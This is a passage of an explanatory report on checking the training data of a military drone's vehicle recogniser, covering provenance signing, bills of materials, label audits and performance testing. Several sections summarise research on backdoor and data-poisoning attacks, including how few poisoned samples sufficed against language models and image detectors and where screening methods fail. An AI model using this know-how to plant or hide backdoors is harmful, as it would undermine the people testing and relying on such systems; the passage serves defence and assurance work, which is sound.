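A valid signature shows that a file is unchanged since someone signed it. If an opponent had the marked vehicles labelled "other" in February and the custodian signed the files in March, every check would pass. Correcting the labels afterwards would make the checks fail, just as tampering would. The signed dataset could also be unrepresentative. If a developer deleted 3,000 difficult images before signing, the manifest would still list every image that remained.

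The joint guidance acknowledges the same limit for content credentials, which are signed records attached to a file that describe its origin and edits. They give context, but a user cannot tell from them alone whether the content is "true". The guidance also advises buyers to consider requiring dataset suppliers to certify that their products contain no *known* compromised data, though a supplier that never checked for tampering could honestly certify this.

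The force's own drones could sign each image as the camera takes it, leaving no unprotected period between collection and storage. The labels would still need their own signature and check because people add them later.

### "Certified data" and data readiness levels

For some engineers, certifying a dataset means judging that it suits a purpose, not just signing it off. Schumeg and Werner (2023), in *Summary of DEVCOM AC Work on Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe work at the US Army's Armaments Center, which develops weapons and ammunition. They wanted each dataset to be "complete and certified" before anyone trained a model on it, as well as secure, clean, labelled, trusted and applicable to the mission. Images certified for a reconnaissance drone used in summer could therefore fail certification for one used in winter.

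Schumeg and Werner treated finding such data as an unsolved problem, and their team was still trying to establish methods for verifying and validating data for safety-critical weapon functions. They listed "data readiness levels" as part of the work but did not define any. The name suggests a scale like the technology readiness levels engineers use to grade how mature an invention is. An official who reads that a dataset is "at level 4" should ask whose scale it is and what evidence level 4 requires.

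The Army also paid two teams for six months of early research. One worked on data cards and model cards, and the other on numerical measures such as *completeness*, the share of values that are not missing, and *uniqueness*, the share of samples that are not duplicates. If 6,000 of the recogniser's 120,000 images were duplicates, the dataset's uniqueness would be 114,000 ÷ 120,000, or 95%. Such measures take little computation but are easy to misread. A dataset with no snow scenes can score 100% for completeness, because the measure counts only empty fields in the images already collected. A team could also compute uniqueness without knowing where any image came from, so a good score would not make up for a missing source record.

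### Bills of materials for AI

A data card describes one dataset, but the recogniser also contains software libraries and perhaps a model that somebody else trained. A *bill of materials* lists every component of a product with its version and supplier. Software buyers already use these lists to find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects their software.

Courtney, a US Navy engineering officer, proposes an AI version of the software bill of materials that would travel with a model from one service to another. It would combine the model card and data card with a history of the training run, lists of pretrained components and software libraries, the results of security attacks on the model, and the government's rights in each part. He notes that the explanatory statement accompanying the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act favours extending software bills of materials to AI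 "where feasible".

The list of pretrained components could change how an official reads the drone's data card. Developers often start with a public image model and train it further on their own images. If the drone's developer did so, the recogniser's behaviour would also depend on the public model's training images. Those images are not among the 120,000, and the public model's makers may never have disclosed them. Courtney adds that some popular public models have licences that forbid commercial or government use.

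The two common file formats are CycloneDX, which has an extension for machine learning, and SPDX, which remains dominant for ordinary software, according to a blog by the vendor Precision Federal. Many teams produce both. The basic fields for each component are its supplier, name, version, other identifiers and dependencies, plus the author and time of the entry. These fields are enough to identify a dataset but not to judge it, so the entry for the recogniser's images should point to the data card and the signed manifest.

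The Department of War (DoW) made some of this record-keeping binding on 8 September 2026, when its instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect. The instruction requires a bill of materials for all software that the department develops, buys or operates. Software teams must also record the "models, versions, and significant datasets used to generate or test software" and include that record in the evidence for the software.

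The wording leaves it unclear whether the second duty covers the recogniser's training images. The duty appears in a part of the instruction about using AI to write software, and *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes it as applying to that use. On that reading, the developer would have to record the coding assistant that wrote the alert display, but not the 120,000 images. However, the same part sets performance and monitoring duties for every "AI-enabled capability", and the stated aim of the record is to trace "AI-driven components", which would include the recogniser. The programme office can avoid a dispute by requiring the full record in the contract.

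Timing is also a problem, because the instruction exempts software developed with research and prototype funding until it moves into acquisition or operational use. A recogniser that began as a prototype could reach the programme office already trained, with no record of its training data. By then the people who collected and labelled the images may have left.

The instruction does address a weakness in earlier rules that Lugo and Davis (2026) found in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* They took an imaginary AI programme through the planning phase of the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway under the policies in force in November 2025 and compared it with an ordinary software programme. The pathway gave consistent direction on general cyber security but weak or no direction on governing training data. Controls on provenance were spread across supplementary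 documents, so each programme office had to interpret them for itself.

### Proving what the developer trained on

A signed manifest identifies the images in a folder, but it can't show that the developer trained the recogniser on those images and no others. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem "proof of training data". In its scheme, the developer gives a verifier the full training data, the code and settings, and a series of *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The developer has to trust the verifier to keep all of this secret.

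The most direct test is to repeat part of the training. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data the developer claims to have used after it, and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Small variations in hardware prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts a difference below a set threshold.

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test based on a model's short-term memory for what it has just seen. For a training item d and weights W, they compute

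M(d, W) = average error on unseen items − error on d.

M is the model's average error on unseen items minus its error on item d, so if those errors are 2.0 and 1.7, M is 0.3. In tests on language models, M tended to jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on an item. A missing jump suggests that the developer may have skipped data it claimed to use. The developer must also commit in advance to the random starting weights and the order of the data. Otherwise, a dishonest developer could choose starting weights close to the finished model and invent a short training run to connect them.

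These checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, but Choi and colleagues consider it nearly certain that any efficient method will miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. For example, suppose a verifier divides training into 1,000 segments and repeats 20 at random. The chance of catching at least one false segment is about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the developer cheated in 100 segments, but only 2% if the developer cheated in one.

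The memory test is also weak at detecting data secretly added to the training set. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) points out that a model can show every sign of having learned the declared data and still have learned from undeclared data too. A backdoor in the recogniser would probably be planted this way, with a few hundred extra images of marked vehicles among 120,000 genuine ones.

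Cryptographers have tried to avoid both sampling and disclosure with *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the secrets behind it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and weights, then proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data and receive answers with proofs. An ally could learn how many of the recogniser's images show snow without seeing any of them, though the count would only be right if the snow had been tagged correctly. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the same principle to adjusting an existing language model, and the trainer also commits to the data beforehand.

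Proofs of this kind are slow. Liu and Sharma cite a 2025 method that takes just under a second per weight update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, proving 100,000 updates to a recogniser with 300 million parameters would take up to 35 days. A developer might accept that for a yearly release but not for overnight retraining.

Liu and Sharma's own method is much faster. During training, a program records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, along with a hash of the data used, and links the entries in a signed chain. It also replays randomly chosen updates to check them. Training a language model with about 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long with this method. A verifier with access to the model and its training data can check which items were used in training, and one with only the finished model can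 still check that test items were not used, which would help the drone's testers protect their withheld images.

Detection is still probabilistic. The practical version also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter a disguised program on its own computer. That assumption may be reasonable for academic rivals, but it is risky if a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated the developer. Liu and Sharma tested their method on language models, so somebody would have to repeat the work for image recognisers.

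It may be simpler for government engineers to take the data and code, train the model themselves and field the resulting weights. They would then know what went into the model, apart from any pretrained component. This research mostly addresses models too expensive to train twice, but training a recogniser on 120,000 images is a small job by comparison. The force would need the right to use the images for this purpose.

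### Data the force may not inspect

The supplier's terms for source C allow the developer to train on its 27,000 images but not to show them to anyone else. The force therefore cannot check the labels on these images, inspect them for tampering or use them to retrain the model. They make up 22.5% of the dataset, so an official who certified all of it would be vouching for many images that no one in government had seen.

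Contracts often produce this result without anyone intending it. As Courtney explains, when the US government buys commercial products, it often accepts the seller's standard licence, which may restrict use to one programme or group of users. Older contracts may define the government's rights in terms of a single service's programme, leaving it unclear whether another service can use the model. The Secretary's January 2026 strategy calls for "any lawful use" terms in future AI contracts, but it does not change existing ones.

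In its September instruction, DoW tells its components to seek broad rights to source code, algorithms and data schemas, which describe how data are organised, but does not list the datasets themselves. It also requires enough data rights to maintain and modify software over the long term. A programme office could argue that retraining is a modification, so the rights must cover the images, but it would do better to do so before signing the contract.

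Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit, lists points to settle with a supplier, including usage rights, access to the data and data pipeline, and access for auditing the model. For the delivery, the programme office can use DoD's *Acquisition and Management of Contractor-Prepared Data* (2025), which replaced a 1993 DoD manual. Nagy suggests also asking whether an independent party will review the training, validation and test data, and if not, why not.

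Suppliers can reasonably object to giving the government a copy of their training data, because a carefully labelled dataset may be their most valuable asset and the copy could reach a competitor. Courtney accepts that stronger government rights would cause friction with some vendors and reduce the number of bidders. However, testers who can't see the training images have trouble ruling out that their test images are among them. That makes performance tests less reliable, although a supplier might argue that they are enough because the force is buying the recogniser, not the data. Sharing only hashes of the training images would reveal exact copies without disclosing any pictures, but would miss copies that someone had cropped or resized.

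The programme office could ask the supplier of source C to let cleared inspectors examine the images at the supplier's premises. If the supplier refuses, the developer can retrain the recogniser on the other 93,000 images and measure how many enemy vehicles it still finds. If the retrained recogniser meets the 90% and 1% requirements, the force can do without the images it was never allowed to see. If it doesn't, the official has to decide whether to certify a recogniser whose performance depends on those images.

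## Checking data for gaps, wrong labels and poisoning

A signed manifest shows only that the files are unchanged, so checkers also have to examine the images. Counting and sampling will find most gaps and careless labeling errors. Poisoning is harder to find because the opponent chooses the poisoned images and may know how the checkers work.

### Comparing the images with the operating conditions

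Suppose the force wants approval to fly the drone over four terrains (farmland, forest, town and mountain) in three seasons (summer, autumn and snowy winter). It also expects three times of day, three altitudes, and vehicles with or without camouflage netting. These conditions make 216 combinations (4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2). If the developer tags every vehicle image with its five conditions, a program can count the images in each combination.

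A less demanding check looks only at pairs of conditions, such as forest with winter, or winter with netting. Terrain forms 12 + 12 + 12 + 8 = 44 pairs with the other four conditions, and those four form 27 + 18 = 45 pairs among themselves, for a total of 89. Software testers often check pairs because one or two settings are enough to trigger many faults.

| Vehicle images in the dataset | Combinations present | Pairs present |
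|---|---|---|
| None from winter | 144 of 216 (67%) | 77 of 89 (87%) |
| None of netted vehicles in winter forest | 207 of 216 (96%) | 89 of 89 (100%) |
| Only 12 well-chosen scenes | 12 of 216 (6%) | 89 of 89 (100%) |

Either check would have exposed the missing snow, but pairwise coverage misses problems that appear only when three conditions combine. The recogniser might handle any two of forest, snow and netting but fail to detect a lorry under netting in a snowy forest, and an enemy would have good reason to hide one there.

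Full coverage catches that gap, but one image is enough to fill a combination, and 500 frames from a single flight past a parked tank still show only one tank. The programme office can deal with this by requiring a minimum number of separate flights and vehicles in each combination, instead of a number of images.

A count covers only the conditions that someone listed. The drone's five conditions, for example, don't include dirt on a sensor or an update to the sensor's software. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) names both as possible causes of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

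### Measuring whether the data match the mission

Coverage counts give every combination equal weight. *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior* (Nagy, 2021) proposes two measures that give more weight to what matters for the mission. Nagy is an engineer at the Naval Air Warfare Center. The Naval Postgraduate School published the paper, and the Navy's ordnance safety office funded it to help review boards judge weapons that use machine learning.

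Both measures concern *attributes*, the pieces of information a model learns to recognise, such as the outline of a turret. For the Training Set Alignment Test, engineers rank the attributes twice, once by importance to the mission and once by how often they occur in the training data. A weighted calculation expresses how well the two rankings match as a percentage, and Nagy advises rejecting anything below 50%. If the drone's engineers ranked turrets first but most of their images showed vehicles with the turret hidden, the score would fall.

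The other measure, StAR-n, separates primary attributes from the secondary ones that a model can use when the primary ones are missing. For each class of object, engineers calculate the share of attributes that are primary and the share of training samples that contain them. If 4 of 10 vehicle attributes are primary and 30,000 of 40,000 vehicle images show them, the engineers plot the point (0.4, 0.75) on a grid that they have already coloured green, yellow and red. The team can still use a dataset if the point falls in red, but they must explain how someone will supervise the model when the unexpected happens.

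Nagy tried StAR-n on 15,000 simulated samples with 17 attributes in five classes. It rated two classes green, two yellow and one red. A simulation can record each sample's attributes automatically, but someone would have to tag the attributes in photographs image by image. Both measures use rankings or ratios, so a dataset of 1,200 images could score as well as one of 120,000. Nagy did not study deliberate attacks, and a poisoned dataset could also score well.

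### Auditing the labels

Two people labelled each of the recogniser's images, and a third settled disagreements. Auditors can estimate how many labels are wrong by asking experts to relabel a random sample. If the experts check 1,200 of the 120,000 images and find 24 errors, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence range of about 1.2% to 2.8%, or roughly 1,450 to 3,350 wrong labels in the whole dataset.

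An average error rate can hide a bad batch, so auditors should also sample each source and each rare condition separately. But small samples can miss many errors. If auditors find no mistakes in 300 images from source B, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or 300 of the source's 30,000 images.

Random sampling offers little protection against deliberate mislabelling. If an opponent had mislabelled 250 of the 120,000 images, a sample of 1,200 would contain two or three of them on average, and the auditors would probably take them for ordinary mistakes.

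The labelling records also show how often the two people agreed, but that figure can be flattering. Suppose each of them called 90% of objects "other" and they agreed on 94% of images. Two people guessing at random in the same proportions would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. *Cohen's kappa*, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A kappa of 0.67 suggests that the labellers often disagreed about the harder objects, perhaps because their instructions were unclear.

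Agreement is also poor evidence of accuracy when labellers make the same mistakes. If each labeller were wrong on 5% of images and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.25%, or 300 images. In practice their errors aren't independent, because they look at the same blurred picture and follow the same instructions. If the instructions don't mention inflatable decoys, both may label every decoy as an enemy vehicle, and the third person won't see those images because the first two agreed.

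Experts who relabel a sample under the same instructions could repeat the error. Auditors therefore need evidence from outside the labelling process. For source B, which came from an ally's exercises, they could compare the labels with logs of where each vehicle was.

### What synthetic images fill and how they mislead

Synthetic images, like the computer-generated scenes from source D, are a cheap way to cover rare combinations, such as netted vehicles in snow at dusk. Their labels are usually exact because the program sets each vehicle's position.

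They can also make a dataset look more complete than it is. If the developer generated snow scenes for all 72 winter combinations, coverage would rise from 67% to 100% even though the dataset had no photographs of vehicles in snow. Checkers should therefore report coverage for real images separately.

A model can also learn the quirks of the software that generated its synthetic images. Suppose all of the recogniser's snow images are synthetic and most contain an enemy vehicle. If the software makes snow look too smooth, the recogniser may learn to associate smooth snow with vehicles, which won't help it recognise them in real snow.

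Realistic faults are particularly hard to simulate. Nagy gives the example of blur, which has to be consistent across a series of images, and notes that simulation gets harder when a model needs hundreds of slight variations of one attribute. Developers can never simulate every variation, so Nagy wants a formal review of the planned variations before any are generated. For the drone, the best check would be a small set of real winter photographs not used in training. If the recogniser finds 92% of vehicles in synthetic snow but only 65% in real snow, the synthetic scenes have not filled the gap in the training data.

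### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

An opponent who poisons data by swapping labels at random makes the whole model worse, and a test on withheld images will probably show it. A backdoor is harder to detect this way because it leaves ordinary performance almost intact. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares the two attacks on small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of images containing the trigger. On the clothing pictures, they reduced accuracy on normal images by at most 3.3 percentage points.

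Testers could look for the trigger, but the National Academies committee considers testing every possible one intractable. A label audit may not help either, because in a *clean-label* attack the opponent alters images but leaves their labels correct.

An opponent can sometimes poison training data without access to a computer. The committee lists camouflage and deception among the methods. An enemy who knew that the force trained its AI on images from its own reconnaissance flights could choose what the cameras recorded. Source A would then contain misleading images, even though every signature from the camera onwards was valid.

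### How many poisoned examples are enough

Researchers used to describe poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which implied that large datasets were safer. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest experiment to test this assumption, run by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the standard amount, which made eight combinations of model and data.

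For each combination, the researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated the training three times, giving 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured this with *perplexity*, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text.

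Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, which adjusts an existing model with a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack, though further training on clean data slowly weakened one kind of backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later safety training that commercial models receive. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to learn.

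Work from 2026 supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters, but not that 250 is a general threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) studies agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up almost half the data. Backdoors commonly worked from about 1,000 examples. By contrast, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports success with 25 poisoned examples and failure with 10, though from only one run at each level. The model, the task and the hidden behaviour all seem to affect how many examples are needed.

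### Do the results apply to military images?

All of these figures come from text. Research on images still mostly reports poisoning as a percentage of the data, and its results vary just as widely. According to *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026), attacks on one common type of image model generally fail below 1%, and some succeed only 40% to 70% of the time at that level. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors in a model that answers questions about pictures worked at 1% but not at 0.1%. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the success rate against an object detector levels off once poisoned images exceed 0.9% of the data.

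For the recogniser, 1% would be 1,200 images. That is not a safe limit, because *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a clean-label attack that worked more than 80% of the time by poisoning 0.1% of a standard image dataset, or 50 of its 50,000 training images.

The closest experiment to the drone is *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO. It trained object detectors on 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and tried to make them label any object as a military truck if the image contained a certain patch. With 20% of the images poisoned, the attack worked at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, it worked up to 52% of the time, but the detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed objects and false detections, fell from 94 to about 72, a drop any competent tester would notice.

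This is mildly reassuring at best. In many cases, the detectors mistook unmarked objects for trucks as frequently as marked ones, so the poisoning may have confused them without creating much of a backdoor. The dataset was also small, and the vehicles in it were unusually large in the frame. Liezenga and colleagues call for larger and more representative military datasets to settle the question.

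None of these experiments closely resembles a recogniser trained on 120,000 aerial images, so nobody can reliably tell the drone's official how many poisoned images an attack would need. Somewhere between 50 and a few thousand seems plausible. The programme office should assume that an opponent who can insert a few hundred images might succeed, and should reject a supplier's argument that the dataset is too big to poison.

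### Screening the images

Some screening methods need only the images. Liezenga and colleagues trained a program called an *autoencoder* to compress ordinary pictures and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar content well and strange patches badly, so a high error in one part of an image is suspicious. On the military vehicle images, a poisoned picture scored higher than a clean one about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the method looks for patches that stand out from their surroundings, so it might miss a painted mark that resembles normal vehicle paint.

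*SCR* searches for a feature that poisoned images share. Yang and colleagues first train a classifier on the suspect data and record its internal response to each image. For each suspect image, they then find the mixture of responses to 30 trusted images of the same class that best matches the suspect image's response. Subtracting this mixture from the suspect image's response removes most normal variation. If many images in one class still deviate in the same direction, the method flags those that deviate furthest.

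Across twelve attacks on three standard datasets, the detection method found more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. On every dataset, each of the eight older methods tested failed on at least one attack. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, the backdoors worked less than 1% of the time.

If the recogniser's data held 250 poisoned images and the method performed as it did on the hardest of the three datasets, it would catch about 249 of them and wrongly flag about 2,350 others. Inspecting 2,600 images by hand would be much easier than inspecting 120,000, but people would still need to know what to look for, because only about one in ten flagged images would be poisoned.

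The method would not work on the recogniser's data without changes. It scores each class by how far its shared deviation is above the median for all classes, divided by the typical distance from that median, and examines only classes that score above a threshold, which is 10 by default. The recogniser has two classes, "enemy vehicle" and "other". Two classes are always equally far from their median, so neither can score above 1, and the method would clear every two-class dataset, poisoned or not. The developer could divide the labels into many types of vehicle and object, but someone would then have to test the method again on those labels.

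Other detectors perform worse when classes differ in size, as in the drone's images, which show far more tractors, cars and sheds than enemy vehicles. In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), a detector found every image poisoned by one simple attack when the classes were the same size. Under heavy imbalance, it found 67% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 54% of the clean ones.

Screening also depends on trusted reference images. Yang and colleagues' method requires 30 images per class that are known to be clean, and detection gets worse with only a handful. The force could photograph its own vehicles under controlled conditions, but it may have few trustworthy images of enemy vehicles.

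*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism about detecting backdoors in general. In its tests on language models, a defender needed about as many labelled examples to learn what triggered a backdoor as the attacker had needed to plant it. But the defender must be able to get those labels, and the drone's inspectors would start without knowing any image that triggers the hidden behaviour.

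The inspectors can at least test their own tools. The National Academies committee suggests simulating a backdoor attack to find out whether the monitors on a running system detect it. A government team could test screening in the same way, by poisoning a copy of the dataset, giving it to the screeners without telling them which images it changed, and counting how many they find. This would be better evidence of how well screening works on the drone's data than results on photographs of cats and lorries.

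### Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Screening can miss an attack that its designers did not foresee. A *certified defence* guarantees that a model's answer will stay the same as long as the opponent changes no more than a certain number of training images. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains this guarantee by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their answers by vote.

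A fixed rule assigns each image to a part based on its content, so adding or removing one image cannot move the others. With 250 parts, the developer trains 250 models on about 480 images each. An inserted or deleted image affects only one part, so it can change at most one model's vote.

Suppose each model may answer "enemy vehicle", "other" or "unclear". For one object, the votes are 170, 60 and 20. Each poisoned image can at worst move one vote from "enemy vehicle" to "other", which narrows the lead of 110 by two. After 54 changes the vote is 116 to 114, and after 55 it is tied at 115. If ties go to "enemy vehicle", the answer survives 55 changes. If they go to "other", it survives only 54. In general, for a winner with n₁ votes and a runner-up with n₂, the guaranteed number is

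⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

where t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering an image counts as two changes, deleting the original and inserting a new one, so the drone's guarantee covers only 27 altered images under either tie rule. It applies only to this object, and an object with a closer vote gets a weaker guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't show that the protected answer is correct, since 170 models can all mistake a tractor for a tank.

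*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds that, for backdoors, the guarantee assumes the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. If a painted mark makes a vehicle hard to recognise even for such a model, an opponent can use it without poisoning the data.

The guarantee lowers accuracy because each model trains on so little data. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, Levine and Feizi got 56% accuracy from 250 models, and the median test image had a guarantee against five changes. With 50 models, accuracy rose to 70% and the median guarantee to nine. Yang and colleagues trained a single newer network on all of the same data and reached 95%. A recogniser that lost that much accuracy would almost certainly miss its 90% requirement, and the drone's small processor would also have to run 250 models instead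 of one.

Later methods improve the trade-off somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each image in several models. However, *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that both voting methods are already close to the best possible if the unproven conjecture in its title is true.

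The defence loses much less accuracy if the opponent can change only labels, because every model can then learn general features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. Levine and Feizi reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, with 250 models and a median guarantee against 124 changed labels. The force could justify assuming that an opponent can change only labels in source A if its drones signed every image as they took it and nobody had staged the scenes.

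### When the opponent controls a whole source

All of these guarantees hold only if the opponent can change no more than a few images. An opponent who controls source C can change 27,000. Even the smallest source, D, has 15,000 images, hundreds of times more than the 54 or 55 in the example. If those images were spread evenly, each of the 250 parts would contain about 60 of them, so the opponent could influence every model that votes. The certificate would still be mathematically correct, but it would not cover this attack.

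The voting idea can still help if the developer divides the data by source. With four models, each trained on one source, the opponent would control only one vote, and the other three models would outvote it if they agreed on an object. This works only if custody records correctly show where each image came from and the opponent has reached only one source. The models would also be less accurate, particularly the one trained only on computer-generated scenes.

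The developer could equip the drone with only the recogniser trained on all the images and use the other four models on the ground to look for disagreements. If three of them recognised a tank with a painted mark and the model trained on source C repeatedly called it "other", the inspectors would know to examine source C's 27,000 images first.

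## Testing performance on data the developer has not seen

A model trained on well-checked images may still miss vehicles, so testers have to measure how many it finds. The developer's own score is a poor guide because the developer may have adjusted the model until it did well on the available images. Testers therefore try the model on images the developer has never used, then test it aboard the drone and with a crew.

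### The four datasets

The Department of Defense's test manual divides a programme's data into four sets, according to who may use them and for what.

| Dataset | Purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the model's weights | Developer |
| Validation | Checking progress during training and choosing settings, such as the number of layers in the model | Developer |
| Test | Measuring what the finished model can and can't do | Developer and testers, so that both evaluate it consistently |
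| Independent test | Measuring operational performance | Test organisations only |

The Department of Defense's guidebook describes a common practice of setting aside 10% to 30% of the data for testing. For the recogniser, 20% would be 24,000 images. Developers often validate the model on different parts of the remaining images in turn. In *k-fold cross-validation*, a program splits those images into k parts, trains the model on all but one, checks it on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once.

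The guidebook allows external testers to take their independent set from the images set aside. This would be convenient for testing the drone, but the images would come from the same four sources as the training data, so a gap such as the missing snow would affect both. The developer would also have had the chance to look at the test images.

The manual sets a stricter standard. The independent set must share no item with the other three, the developer must never receive it, and it should contain both new and familiar kinds of example. It should also follow existing military planning scenarios and allow for erroneous inputs. The test agency could meet this standard by flying over a region that none of the four sources covers, partly in winter, and keeping the frames blurred by a smeared lens.

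The programme manager and the test organisations must also establish a *trusted agent* to help build and maintain the test datasets. The agent helps the test organisations choose the independent set, but the organisations are responsible for withholding it. The department doesn't define "trusted agent" in the manual or specify how independent the agent must be. This is a weakness, because the programme manager usually wants the drone to pass. The test agency could require the agent to have no financial tie to the developer and to log everyone who opens the files.

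### How leakage inflates a score

*Leakage* happens when information about the test images reaches the model or its developer before the test. This can easily happen with video, because a camera recording 30 frames a second takes 300 nearly identical pictures of a parked tank in ten seconds. If a program assigns those frames to datasets at random, some will end up in the training set and others in the test set.

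Suppose 40% of the vehicles in the test images have near-copies in the training set, and a recogniser finds 99% of those vehicles but only 85% of the others. Its score is 0.4 × 99 + 0.6 × 85 = 90.6%, so it passes a 90% requirement even though it would find only 85% of the vehicles on a new flight.

The manual's ban on shared items might not prevent this, because neighbouring frames are different images with different hashes. Testers should keep all frames from one flight in the same set, and preferably all pictures of the same vehicle. They can't do this for the 9,000 images from source C whose photographer is unknown, which is a good reason to keep source C out of any test set.

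Repeated testing also leaks information. Suppose the developer submits 20 versions of the recogniser, each of which would find 88% of vehicles in the long run, and the testers score all of them on the same 400 vehicles. Chance alone would typically move each score by about 1.6 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the best score would probably be about 91%, and the developer could submit that version as a pass. Versions of one model share many errors, so the real gain would be smaller. Testers can limit this gain by capping the number of attempts and reporting only a pass or a fail. They can also add new images to the independent set, which is already expected to grow under the manual.

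In its guidebook, the department advises testers to check whether the model did much worse on the test data than on the training and validation data. A large drop suggests that the model has memorised its training images. Leakage between the datasets hides that drop, so similar scores are reassuring only if the datasets were properly separated.

### Recall, false-positive rate and precision

Suppose a flight passes over 100,000 objects, of which 100 are enemy vehicles, and the recogniser exactly meets its two requirements.

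| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy vehicle | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other object | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Four common measures come from this table:

- *Recall* is the share of enemy vehicles that the recogniser finds: 90 / 100 = 90%.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags: 999 / 99,900 = 1%.
- *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct: 90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.
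- *Accuracy* is the share of all objects that it classifies correctly: (90 + 98,901) / 100,000 ≈ 99%.

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures for the drone, because a recogniser that never produced an alert would be 99.9% accurate but would find nothing.

Precision depends heavily on how common enemy vehicles are. If r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the *base rate*, the share of objects that are enemy vehicles, then

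precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

On a test set with 1,000 enemy vehicles and 1,000 other objects, the same recogniser would give 900 correct alerts and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99%. A supplier could truthfully report that figure even if 92% of the product's alerts were wrong in use. Testers should recalculate precision using the base rate they expect on missions. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09% for half of the alerts to be correct on the flight over 100,000 objects.

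The manual's examples of metrics are accuracy, precision and recall. The drone's testers should add the false-positive rate because it doesn't change with the base rate. It does depend on how many of the other objects look like vehicles.

The developer can trade recall against the false-positive rate by changing the threshold score an object must pass to trigger an alert. Suppose a higher threshold lowers recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. The flight then produces 80 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so the crew has about 900 fewer false alerts to check but misses ten more vehicles. An *ROC curve* plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold, so commanders can see the available choices. The department's guidebook makes testers responsible for checking that the metrics reflect what matters to the system's users.

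The F1 score, which the TNO poisoning experiment used, combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A recogniser with 90% recall and 50% precision gets the same F1 score, 0.64, as one with 50% recall and 90% precision. Few commanders would consider the two equally good, because the second misses half of the enemy's vehicles.

Averages can also hide a failure in one condition. If 10% of the vehicles in the test set are in snow, a recogniser that finds 60% of those and 94% of the others scores 90.6% overall and passes. Testers should report the results for each terrain and season separately.

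### How many trials are enough

Suppose the force also requires the recogniser to miss an entire convoy on fewer than 1% of the occasions when the drone flies past one. If p is the true failure rate and the passes are independent, the chance of n passes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim 95% confidence, testers need a run of successes so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the failure rate were 1%:

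0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

They therefore need 299 passes with no failures. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, they need 2,995, by the same calculation with 0.999. At five passes a day, the first test takes 60 days and the second 599.

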